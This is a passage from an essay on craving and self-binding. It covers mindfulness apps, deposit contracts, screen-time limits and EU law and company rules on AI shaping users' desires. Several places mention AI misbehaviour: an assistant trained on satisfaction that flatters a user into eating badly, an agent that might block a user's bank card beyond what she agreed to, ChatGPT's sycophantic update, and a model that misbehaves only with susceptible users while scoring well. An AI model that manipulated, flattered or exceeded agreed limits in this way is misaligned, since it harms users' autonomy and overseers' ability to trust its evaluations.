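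That financial interest is a reason to look for trials by people without one, but it doesn't make the findings false. Brewer also helped run and publish the trial in which his app failed to increase quitting. The iCanQuit result raises less concern. Psychiatric News' *Smoking Cessation App That Teaches Acceptance Shows Promise* reports that a company licensed that app only after the trial and that Bricker has no financial interest in the company.

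### Craving for food

Food is a harder case than cigarettes because nobody can give up eating. In *Testing a mobile mindful eating intervention targeting craving-related eating*, Mason, Jhaveri and colleagues (2018) gave a 28-day app to 104 overweight or obese women. The app taught them to notice what triggered their eating, ask whether they really felt better after eating biscuits, and stay with a craving until it faded. Eating in response to cravings fell by 40%, and 78 women finished the course within seven months.

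The study had no comparison group. The researchers also accepted only women who reported craving-related eating at least three times in replies to nine text messages, and people selected when a problem is at its worst often improve without help. Brewer, who also worked on this study, owned stock in the company that made the app.

Keeping a record of cravings may by itself reduce them. In *Brief Remote Intervention to Manage Food Cravings and Emotions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 165 people kept a diary of their food cravings for a week, and some also practised mindful eating and made specific plans for resisting. Cravings fell over the week, but the groups did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted.

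*Awareness drives changes in reward value which predict eating behavior change* (Taylor, Moseley and colleagues, 2021) applied the Rescorla-Wagner model to eating. The researchers first gave 64 women an eating app for eight weeks, though 18 did not complete the final assessment. As the women used the craving tool, they expected less reward from eating and ate less. The researchers then looked at 1,119 people who had used the app on their own. Expected reward fell again but eating did not, so people can apparently learn to expect less reward from eating without eating less.

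The model also does not distinguish between reasons for a low reward. Taylor and colleagues include guilt and self-blame among the bad feelings people may notice after eating. If an assistant shamed Colin whenever he had a takeaway, he would feel less content afterwards, and the expected value of takeaways would fall just as it would if he had found them greasy. A developer who saw only the falling value could not tell which was the cause.

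Two randomised trials from May 2026 give better evidence that mindful eating courses can work. Van Beekum, Rodhain and colleagues (2026), in *The mind-eat program leads to greater improvements in mindful, emotional, and external eating*, compared a mindful eating programme with education based on intuitive eating. Adults in the mindful eating programme improved more on measures of eating in response to emotions and to the sight or smell of food. Sanchez Vidaña, Ahorsu and colleagues (2026), in *Mindfulness-based eating awareness training (MB-EAT)*, also found that emotional eating fell among students in Hong Kong.

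It is less clear that an app alone can reduce craving. *eBEfree* (Senra, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of an app for binge eating, but the app teaches self-compassion and facts about binge eating as well as mindfulness. Even if the app helps, the trial cannot show how much mindfulness contributes.

### When meditation makes people feel worse

Estimates of how often meditation causes harm depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. Farias and colleagues reviewed 83 studies in 2020 and found adverse events in about 8% of participants. The rate was about 4% in experiments and 33% in observational studies, and the most common problems were anxiety and depression. In 2021, Britton and colleagues questioned 96 people in detail after eight-week mindfulness programmes. Of these, 58% reported at least one unpleasant effect of meditating, and between 6% and 14% reported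 lasting bad effects.

Some of these people might have felt worse anyway. Hirshberg and colleagues found that people taking a standard mindfulness course were no more likely to get worse than people on a waiting list. An app's two-minute exercise is probably safer than the courses in this research, which usually involve much more meditation.

Jackson and colleagues found nine studies of smokers that measured mental health. One found that stress fell more with mindfulness training, and the others found no meaningful difference between the groups. This is mildly reassuring, though a few people could have become very anxious without changing the average much. *Mindfulness-Based Mobile Health to Address Unhealthy Eating Among Middle-Aged Sexual Minority Women*, a 2023 trial of Brewer's eating app, notes that researchers did not yet understand how safe this approach was.

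A recording can't notice when someone looks distressed, as a teacher in a class might. Ruth's assistant should tell her before she starts that some people find these exercises upsetting, ask now and then how she feels after them, and offer another method if they make her panic. It should be more careful with anyone who has had an eating disorder, because dwelling on how bad they felt after a meal could make them worse.

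### Altered desires or more freedom?

The finding of a weaker link between craving and smoking fits Ruth's aims best, though the evidence for it is thin. If she still wants a cigarette after a late shift but no longer has to have one, the app has left her desire in place and made her freer not to act on it. In Frankfurt's terms, she is now moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, and she has brought this about largely through her own practice. This is also close to non-attachment, which does not require her to dislike cigarettes.

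This skill also has an advantage for consent. Colin has to observe the urge himself, so a company can't make him do it secretly, the way it could make his feed duller. His employer could still pressure him to take the course, but once he has learned the skill, he can decide whether to use it on cigarettes, on videos or not at all.

Lowering the expected value of a cigarette changes what a person wants. *Self-Regulation Without Force*, an article Brewer co-wrote, presents this kind of learning as an alternative to struggling with oneself. Someone who has noticed that cake leaves her feeling ill doesn't need much willpower to refuse it. The change is hard to object to if she learned this from her own experience, but it would be much easier to object to if the app had taught her to feel ashamed.

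A lower value of this kind also differs from a change in what someone cares about most. iCanQuit prompted people to name what mattered to them, such as family or health, and to plan small actions like going for a walk with a partner. Yet its users' scores on a questionnaire about living by their values changed no more than those of QuitGuide users. Bricker and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was too general to detect the effect. If the questionnaire was accurate, people quit without any wider change in how they lived, which is what Ruth asked for.

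A Buddhist designer might hope for more than this, and might share Visvader's worry that a mind freed from one desire will produce another. The trial offers some evidence about this, because iCanQuit users were also more likely than QuitGuide users to have given up all tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. Most of the extra quitters had therefore probably not just switched to vaping, though they may have been eating more.

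## Can people authorise the change in advance by binding themselves?

A mindfulness exercise helps Ruth only if she does it when an urge comes, and on her worst nights she may not bother. The one-day delay on cigarette orders, which she also agreed to, applies whether or not she wants it at the time. It is a commitment device, an arrangement people make now to restrict or penalise their own later choices. So her assistant needs a rule for what to do when she demands a packet at midnight.

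### Ulysses and the mast

Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He also plugged the crew's ears with wax and told them to tie him tighter if he signalled to be freed.

The economist Thomas Schelling began writing about self-binding in the late 1970s. He thought people often behave like two people, one who wants healthy lungs and another who loves tobacco. One of his examples was a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address his letter to his licensing board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter. Schelling also asked what an obstetrician should do if a woman tells him to refuse her anaesthetic during labour and then begs for it. He found no general rule for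 deciding which request to obey.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster described self-binding as an indirect way for people with imperfect willpower to act rationally. On his account, it has to change something in the outside world, so a private resolution to quit doesn't count. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted that constitutions, often described as a society binding itself, may be a way for some people to bind others. An employer that puts its staff's phones on a timer and calls this a commitment is also binding other people.

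### Why Monday's plan fails on Friday

Economists often explain broken resolutions by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple version of the model, a person values a choice like this:

value = what happens now + β × (everything that happens later)

β is a number below 1, so later rewards and costs count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking on Friday night would give Imran 10 units of pleasure and take away 15 units on Saturday, and that his β is 0.5. On Monday both days lie ahead, so he values smoking at 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5 and plans to abstain. On Friday the pleasure is immediate, so he values smoking at 10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5 and smokes, even though he has learned nothing new since Monday.

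A deposit that he would lose by smoking could stop him, but it would have to be worth more than 5 units. Whether he makes a large enough deposit depends on how accurately he predicts his present bias. If he expects to have none on Friday, he will see no need for a deposit. If he knows that his β is 0.5, he can choose a deposit that works. He does worst if he expects some present bias but underestimates it. Suppose he thinks his β is 0.6. He will calculate that a deposit of 2 is enough, because 10 − 0.6 × 17 = −0.2. But on Friday the true figure will be 10 − 0.5 × 17 = +1.5, so he will smoke and lose the deposit too.

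A delay works differently, by putting the pleasure in the future as well. If a packet ordered on Friday night would not arrive until Saturday, Imran would again value the order at −2.5. *Just One More Clip* argues that short videos have the opposite effect and worsen present bias, because each decision about whether to continue takes less time than the temptation lasts. Colin only ever has to decide whether to watch the next clip, not whether to spend the next hour watching.

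Nothing in the model proves that Monday's Imran is right. Economists usually side with him because he gives Friday and Saturday equal weight, but siding with him is a value judgement, as is giving priority to anyone's calmer self.

### Smokers who stake their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a deposit contract called CARES with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's staff approached smokers in the street. Those who signed put money into an account that paid no interest, and a collector visited most of them every week to collect more. After six months, the bank returned the money to clients who passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave their money to charity. The average client staked about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

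Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed. Six months later, 29 passed the test and 54 failed. The researchers tested people again after a year, at short notice and with no money at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than people who had not, depending on how the researchers counted those who did not take the test.

This is a large effect for an offer that nine in ten people refused, and it is probably too large to come from the contract alone. An increase of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people is about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the second test. The offer may have prompted some people to quit without signing, as Giné and colleagues acknowledge, or the estimate may be partly due to chance.

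The contract also seems to have changed some people's behaviour without changing what they wanted. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, held out because she was afraid of losing her savings. She got the money back, relapsed after about a year and was soon smoking 20 a day. She resembles Payutto's Harry, who sweeps the floor only for the sweets. Two other clients were still not smoking three years later, but both thought they would have quit eventually without the contract.

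Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with plain rewards. The 2,538 participants were employees of the American company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 by quitting smoking. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with about $650 more if they quit. Ninety percent of those assigned to the rewards accepted, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to the deposits.

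Mainly for this reason, rewards did better overall. After six months, 15.7% of the people assigned to rewards had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to deposits and 6% of those who got only the usual help. But the researchers estimated that among the few who would have accepted either scheme, deposits raised the quit rate by 13 percentage points more than rewards did (plausible range 3 to 23). By twelve months, about half of the quitters in every group had relapsed or had not sent in a sample to show they were still not smoking.

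### Limits on phones

Milder commitments are much more popular. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and let some of them set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override one immediately. Over 12 weeks, this group used social media and similar apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the final weeks 78% still had limits that restricted their use.

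The researchers had walked people through setting the limits, which probably raised the numbers. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), that people rarely use the limits built into their phones, partly because the settings are hard to find. In the experiment, some people could extend their time immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. The researchers are still comparing these versions, but they expect that even a short wait can help if temptation fades quickly, as it does in Imran's case.

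The same experiment suggests that using something less can make people want it less. The researchers paid some participants to cut down on the apps for three weeks, and six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them 12 minutes a day less than the other participants. So a person who binds only her behaviour may also end up with different desires, and someone should tell her this before she agrees.

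Other recent studies show how much depends on strictness:

- *One Sec* makes people wait briefly before an app opens and lets them change their minds. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week field experiment with 280 people in which it cut openings by 57%.
- *Wellspent* interrupts people who pass their own limit, but they can dismiss the reminder. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), a trial with 70 people, it cut use of their most troublesome app by about 29 minutes a day. It did not significantly reduce problematic social media use, the main outcome. One of the researchers' affiliations was the company that makes the app.
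- Blocking the phone's internet connection altogether is stricter. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, found that this also improved mental health and well-being. But only 57% of participants installed the blocker and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*.

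Limits can also backfire. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent more time on an app, perhaps because they treated the limit as an allowance. Only very low limits helped, such as 15 seconds on Pinterest during a five-minute task.

*SwitchTube* (2026) reports that stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but a tool does nothing for people who delete it in annoyance. An AI assistant might do better because it could block another football clip while letting through a call from Colin's daughter. It might also do worse because Colin could persuade it at midnight to allow one more video, whereas Odysseus's crew had wax in their ears and could not hear him plead.

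### Why so few people sign

If many people are present-biased and know it, they should be eager to bind themselves. In a lecture, the economist Laibson (2018) called people's reluctance to do so "the commitment puzzle". He gave few examples of common commitments, including software that blocks websites and, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. Part of his answer is that people who don't foresee their own lapses prefer not to commit.

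People can have respectable reasons for refusing to bind themselves, though a Buddhist designer might conclude that those who refuse need binding most. Only about 18% of the smokers who received the CARES offer said they wanted to stop immediately. A poor family may need its savings before six months are up. About two-thirds of the people who signed lost their money, so refusing was sensible for many. If Imran is too optimistic about Friday, the assistant can show him that he has smoked on nine of the last ten Fridays. If he still declines, binding him anyway would be strong paternalism.

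Self-binding is a real form of consent, but only a minority of people want it when it costs anything. An assistant can't presume that someone consents just because they keep giving in to cravings.

### Precepts and the freedom to leave

Buddhists have long bound themselves, mostly in ways that are easy to undo. Lay followers may take five precepts, which include abstaining from intoxicants. Each is worded as a training rule that the person undertakes. A layman who gets drunk is not fined and can take the precept again the next day. Elster might not count a precept recited alone as self-binding, but people often take precepts in front of monks and neighbours, which makes a lapse more embarrassing.

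Some lay Buddhists take eight precepts on observance days, which follow the phases of the moon. They give up sex, entertainment, perfume and eating after noon. In AN 8.41 the follower reflects that arahants live like this all their lives, and that he will do so for one day and night. Many men in Thailand and Myanmar make a longer commitment through temporary ordination, becoming monks for a few weeks or for the three months of the rainy season and then going back to their jobs.

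Under the Theravāda monastic code, even a monk who ordained for life may leave just by telling someone who understands him that he is giving up the training. The statement doesn't count if he is insane or delirious, or if he is only wondering aloud what it would be like to leave. A monk who leaves can usually return to being a monk, but not if he had sex before leaving. Leaving brings more shame in Sri Lanka than in Thailand.

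A Buddhist designer should take seriously that the Buddhist monastic order lets its members leave. The order exists to help people end craving, and its members have publicly asked for that help. If wanting to end someone's craving were enough to justify holding them to an old decision, the order would have the best claim to do so.

### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model compared a person's earlier and later selves, open their paper with a similar conflict. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

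The earlier Alice has a strong case. She foresaw this request and said how to handle it, so the assistant can't treat it as new information. If it gives in whenever she asks, the agreement doesn't protect her. The only change since she made the agreement may be that the burger is closer, while her health problems are the same.

The later Alice can reply that she is the one who has to live under the rule. Her doctor may have given her better news, or she may have found that the diet makes her miserable. The rule is also vague, since "unhealthy" could cover a burger, a birthday cake or most of what her friends eat. Thomas Hobbes argued more generally in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. If Alice breaks a promise to a friend, she lets the friend down, but nobody else was relying on her to keep to her diet.

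Psychiatry offers the best evidence on what people want in such cases. A self-binding directive lets someone with a condition such as bipolar disorder instruct doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 12% rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Some opponents doubted that the directives would work, and others had ethical objections.

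These answers came from people who chose to complete an online survey, and approving of a directive is easier than living under one. Still, they show that many people who know what it is like to lose their judgement would want others to overrule them. This supports the earlier Alice less than it seems to, because these people wanted protection from episodes in which they could not judge well, whereas Alice is hungry and can explain clearly what she is ordering. Refusing her outright because of present bias would treat an ordinary weakness as an illness.

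A delay respects both the earlier and the later Alice better than fully obeying either. The earlier Alice can't take away the later Alice's right to change her mind, but she can decide how the later Alice must exercise it. If the earlier Alice arranged for a cancellation to take effect the next morning, the assistant would refuse her a burger tonight but accept what she decides tomorrow.

### Terms for a contract with an AI

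For Ruth, a fair contract might have these terms:

- She asked for the restriction herself, without prompting.
- It covers cigarette orders that she places through the assistant, and nothing else.
- It lapses after three months unless she renews it.
- She can cancel it whenever she likes, and the cancellation takes effect 24 hours later.
- The company earns the same whether she smokes or not.

Suppose that in February she sincerely changes her mind, because she would rather smoke five a day than feel as she does now. At midnight the assistant can't tell this from a craving, but it doesn't have to, because a considered decision will still be there the next night, when a craving will often have passed. It should not use the 24 hours to argue with her or ask her to justify herself. Withdrawal can last longer than a day, so she will sometimes cancel and regret it. Leaving the decision with her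 means accepting that risk, since a much longer delay would start to resemble a refusal.

The expiry date protects her from a contract she has forgotten or that no longer suits her. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for an AI that keeps serving someone's original preferences after they have legitimately changed their mind. Automatic renewal would bring this problem back, so the contract should end unless she renews it.

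Consent obtained by nagging is a harder case. Suppose the assistant suggests a deposit contract to Imran every evening, and on the thirteenth evening he agrees mostly so that it will stop asking. Requiring people to ask for a contract unprompted would rule this out, but it would also exclude people who don't know that such contracts exist. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that Cass Sunstein, commenting on the trial by Halpern and colleagues, saw the challenge as finding a way to "nudge" people into deposit programmes. One clear offer seems harmless if it is for a limit that Imran can lift the next day. If he could lose money, the assistant should at most mention once that such contracts exist, then wait for him to raise the subject. It should also ask him to confirm on a day when he isn't feeling guilty.

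An agent that controls its user's accounts can restrict more than the user agreed to. Suppose Ruth agreed to have her assistant delay her cigarette orders. She can still walk to the shop, but if the assistant also manages her bank card, it could block the payment there, and it might reason that this is what she really wanted. The contract should therefore name the means as well as the goal. Ruth agreed only to a delay on orders, so her card must still work. A simple timer that the agent can't alter should end the restriction, since otherwise she would need the agent's cooperation to be free of it.

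The last term concerns how the company makes money. A company that keeps forfeited deposits gains when its customers fail. Having an insurer pay the company for each successful quitter sounds better, but it gives the company a reason to make cancelling difficult. CARES gave forfeited deposits to charity, which made it fairly close to neutral, although the bank still earned something from holding the money and from the publicity. Karlan was also president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

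A delay can't protect anyone from a provider that changes their judgement in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues give a second version of Alice's story, in which the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. If this Alice decided to cancel her contract, she would still want to the next morning. If the company took a commission on the burgers, it would have little reason to correct the assistant.

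For the same reason, the 24-hour wait should apply only to restrictions on what Ruth can do, not to methods that change what she wants. Waiting a day for cigarettes leaves her judgement as it was, but another day of an exercise or a device that weakens her desires could change the judgement she needs to decide whether to go on. So she may have to wait until tomorrow night for her cigarettes, but if she tells the assistant to stop the training, it should stop at once.

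## What do AI laws and company policies say about shaping users' desires?

Colin hasn't agreed to anything, whereas Ruth can negotiate the terms of her contract. If the company behind his assistant decided to weaken his taste for cigarettes without telling him, only the law or the company's own rules could protect him. The most relevant law is the European Union's AI Act, which has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025.

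### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies only when four conditions all hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
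- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explain these terms. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by using a masked sound or drawing attention to one thing so that the person misses another. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they can count as manipulative even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate people because developers trained it on human feedback.

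Suppose the company secretly fills Colin's feed with duller videos after midnight. This probably meets the second condition, because it works only if he doesn't notice. It may well meet the third too, because the Commission thinks an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and Colin goes to bed without knowing that the feed was arranged to bore him. But the article protects only decisions and behaviour, so the ban would not apply to even a large change in what Colin wanted if it changed nothing he did.

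Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired decision. The Commission reads the list narrowly. Extreme poverty counts and over-indebtedness may, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits lonely people could therefore break only the first ban. Marta might have some protection under the second if her debts were serious and a chatbot used them to frighten her out of claiming unpaid wages.

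### A chatbot that secretly helps people quit

The Commission discusses a hypothetical case similar to Colin's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from habits such as smoking. It says the ban does not cover this chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. On this reading, Article 5 would allow a system that secretly reduced craving and harmed nobody.

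Unlike people who use a therapeutic chatbot, Colin has not chosen therapy. But the Commission bases its conclusion about the smoking chatbot on the lack of significant harm, and Colin would be harmed no more than someone who had signed up. Elsewhere the Commission does give weight to consent. It says that subliminal language teaching is not manipulative if users know about it and freely agree, and it expects explicit consent when psychological treatment uses subliminal techniques.

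Reading the ban narrowly makes some sense because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and few people would want a fine that large for a harmless trick. The result is still odd, because the Commission says the ban exists to protect autonomy, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Losing some control over one's own desires does not count unless it leads to one of these harms. The ban therefore leaves room for strong paternalism by hidden means, as long as it causes none of them.

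It is less likely to go well when the aim is broader than quitting smoking. In another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes people to exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack. The ban applies even though the provider wanted them to be healthy. If a Buddhist designer secretly weakened Colin's attachment to his job and he resigned, his lost income might also count as significant harm. The designer could answer that Colin is calmer now, but a regulator would find that benefit much harder to weigh than the benefits of giving up cigarettes.

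None of these readings is final. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that legislators have since added prohibitions to Article 5, in force from 2 December 2026. These concern AI-generated images and video and the protection of children, so they don't help Colin.

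### Addictive design

Consumer law might help him more because it does not require significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects.

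The drafters were presumably thinking of companies that keep people online. But a company that secretly manipulated Colin into leaving would also be manipulating his decision about whether to continue. Article 10 might cover both cases, if courts accept that the choice and order of videos are part of an interface.

The proposal also covers features that lead to compulsive or excessive use, which is closer to craving than anything in the AI Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The proposal would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A draft seen by journalists before publication also covered AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating a relationship,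 according to a Chinese financial news report (东方财富网, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*, 2026).

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use could also classify books and television as addictive. The last point is partly right, since someone has to decide how much use is excessive. But lawmakers don't need a diagnosis to address self-control problems like those that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found among social media users. An off switch also lets each user decide how much is excessive, which answers much of the objection.

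Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Colin would have to find the switch and press it, probably when he was tired. The proposal would ban interface designs that undermine compliance, so a company that buried the switch in a menu could be breaking the law. Even so, the switch would help Ruth, who wants to use it, more than Colin, who doesn't, which seems about right for adults.

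These rules are still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force. Meanwhile, the Commission has been using the Digital Services Act, which already covers large platforms. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

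American state laws have focused on protecting children and on telling users that chatbots are not human. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users of this regularly. California requires companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. A Washington State law passed in 2026 restricts techniques, such as excessive praise, that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. This comes closest to regulating how chatbots make users want to keep using them, but the restriction would not protect lonely adults.

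New York and California also restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Their laws define these mainly by whether the feed uses a person's data to choose what to show. This makes them easier to enforce because nobody has to measure craving, but they would treat a personalised feed of music lessons the same as a feed designed to keep children awake.

Courts have started to consider harm directly. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become hooked on them as a child. The case was about the platforms' design, not particular posts. The verdict doesn't bind other courts. A company that made someone want its product less would be unlikely to face such a claim unless the person could point to an injury.

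### What companies tell their models to do

AI companies' own rules deal with wellbeing more directly than the law does. Anthropic published the current form of its rulebook for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good and not out of compulsion.

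Claude's constitution also warns against paternalism. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, relays its advice not to be needlessly preachy or condescending. A Lawfare critic complains that the constitution lists at least fourteen competing values "in no particular order" and leaves Claude to weigh them. This is mostly fair, but the constitution does give some guidance on conflicts between a person's welfare and their autonomy. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy.

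Anthropic's rules on secrecy are stricter than the AI Act's. They tell Claude not to influence people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason, even for their own good, and to treat any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. A separate rule bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to manipulate users *against their interests*. An insurer might argue that secretly putting Colin off cigarettes serves his interests, but the general rule would still forbid it.

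OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that part of it explains how the model balances users' autonomy with precautions against harm or abuse. That description leaves much open about how the model should treat adults. OpenAI is clearer about teenagers, for whom safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals, according to techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*.

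In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This second measure is awkward for anyone trying to reduce craving, because if ChatGPT taught Ruth to handle her urges so well that she no longer needed it, the measure would not distinguish her from a dissatisfied customer.

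Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly list harmful outputs to avoid. Meta's best-known chatbot rules, an internal document that Reuters obtained in 2025, also dealt mainly with what a chatbot may say. Neither document gives much guidance on when a chatbot should try to change what a user wants.

### Two requests

Suppose Ruth says, "Help me stop wanting cigarettes." The laws and the companies' rules all allow an assistant to help her. The Commission would probably treat even unusual methods as lawful if she understood and agreed to them. Anthropic's test of reliance is also useful here, because Ruth wants to learn to watch her urges and might not endorse relying on an assistant that just blocked every cigarette order.

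The rules are less helpful when she demands a packet at midnight, because neither respect for her autonomy nor concern for her wellbeing settles whether to follow that request or her earlier one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI provides anything like a 24-hour wait, so she would have to arrange one herself.

Now suppose Colin asks for another packet of cigarettes and enough football videos to last until one in the morning, and says he has no wish to change. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should probably order the cigarettes, since smoking is legal and mainly endangers him. Doing so would also count as success by OpenAI's measure, because he would leave with what he came for.

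The videos are less dangerous but harder to judge. Anthropic counts enabling unhealthy patterns as bad for people and paternalism as disrespectful. An assistant could be accused of enabling an unhealthy pattern if it lined up videos every night, and of paternalism if it refused. Asking what Colin would endorse on reflection doesn't settle this, because he hasn't said. The assistant could reasonably find the videos, mention once that he had wanted to be up at six, and offer to stop the feed at midnight, but it should leave him alone if he declined.

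A Buddhist designer might be disappointed that none of these rules treats craving as a harm in itself. Under them, Colin's contentment is a reason to leave his desires as they are.

### Rules and behaviour

A published rule is only weak evidence of what a model does. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but admits that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people when an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

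Companies can test their models against their own rules, and OpenAI has said it does. But a model that misbehaves only with a few susceptible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could still get a good average score.

Letting outside researchers follow consenting users for several months would provide better evidence. The researchers could check whether people like Colin, who never asked for help, were ordering fewer cigarettes than before, and whether anything the assistant had told them could explain the drop.
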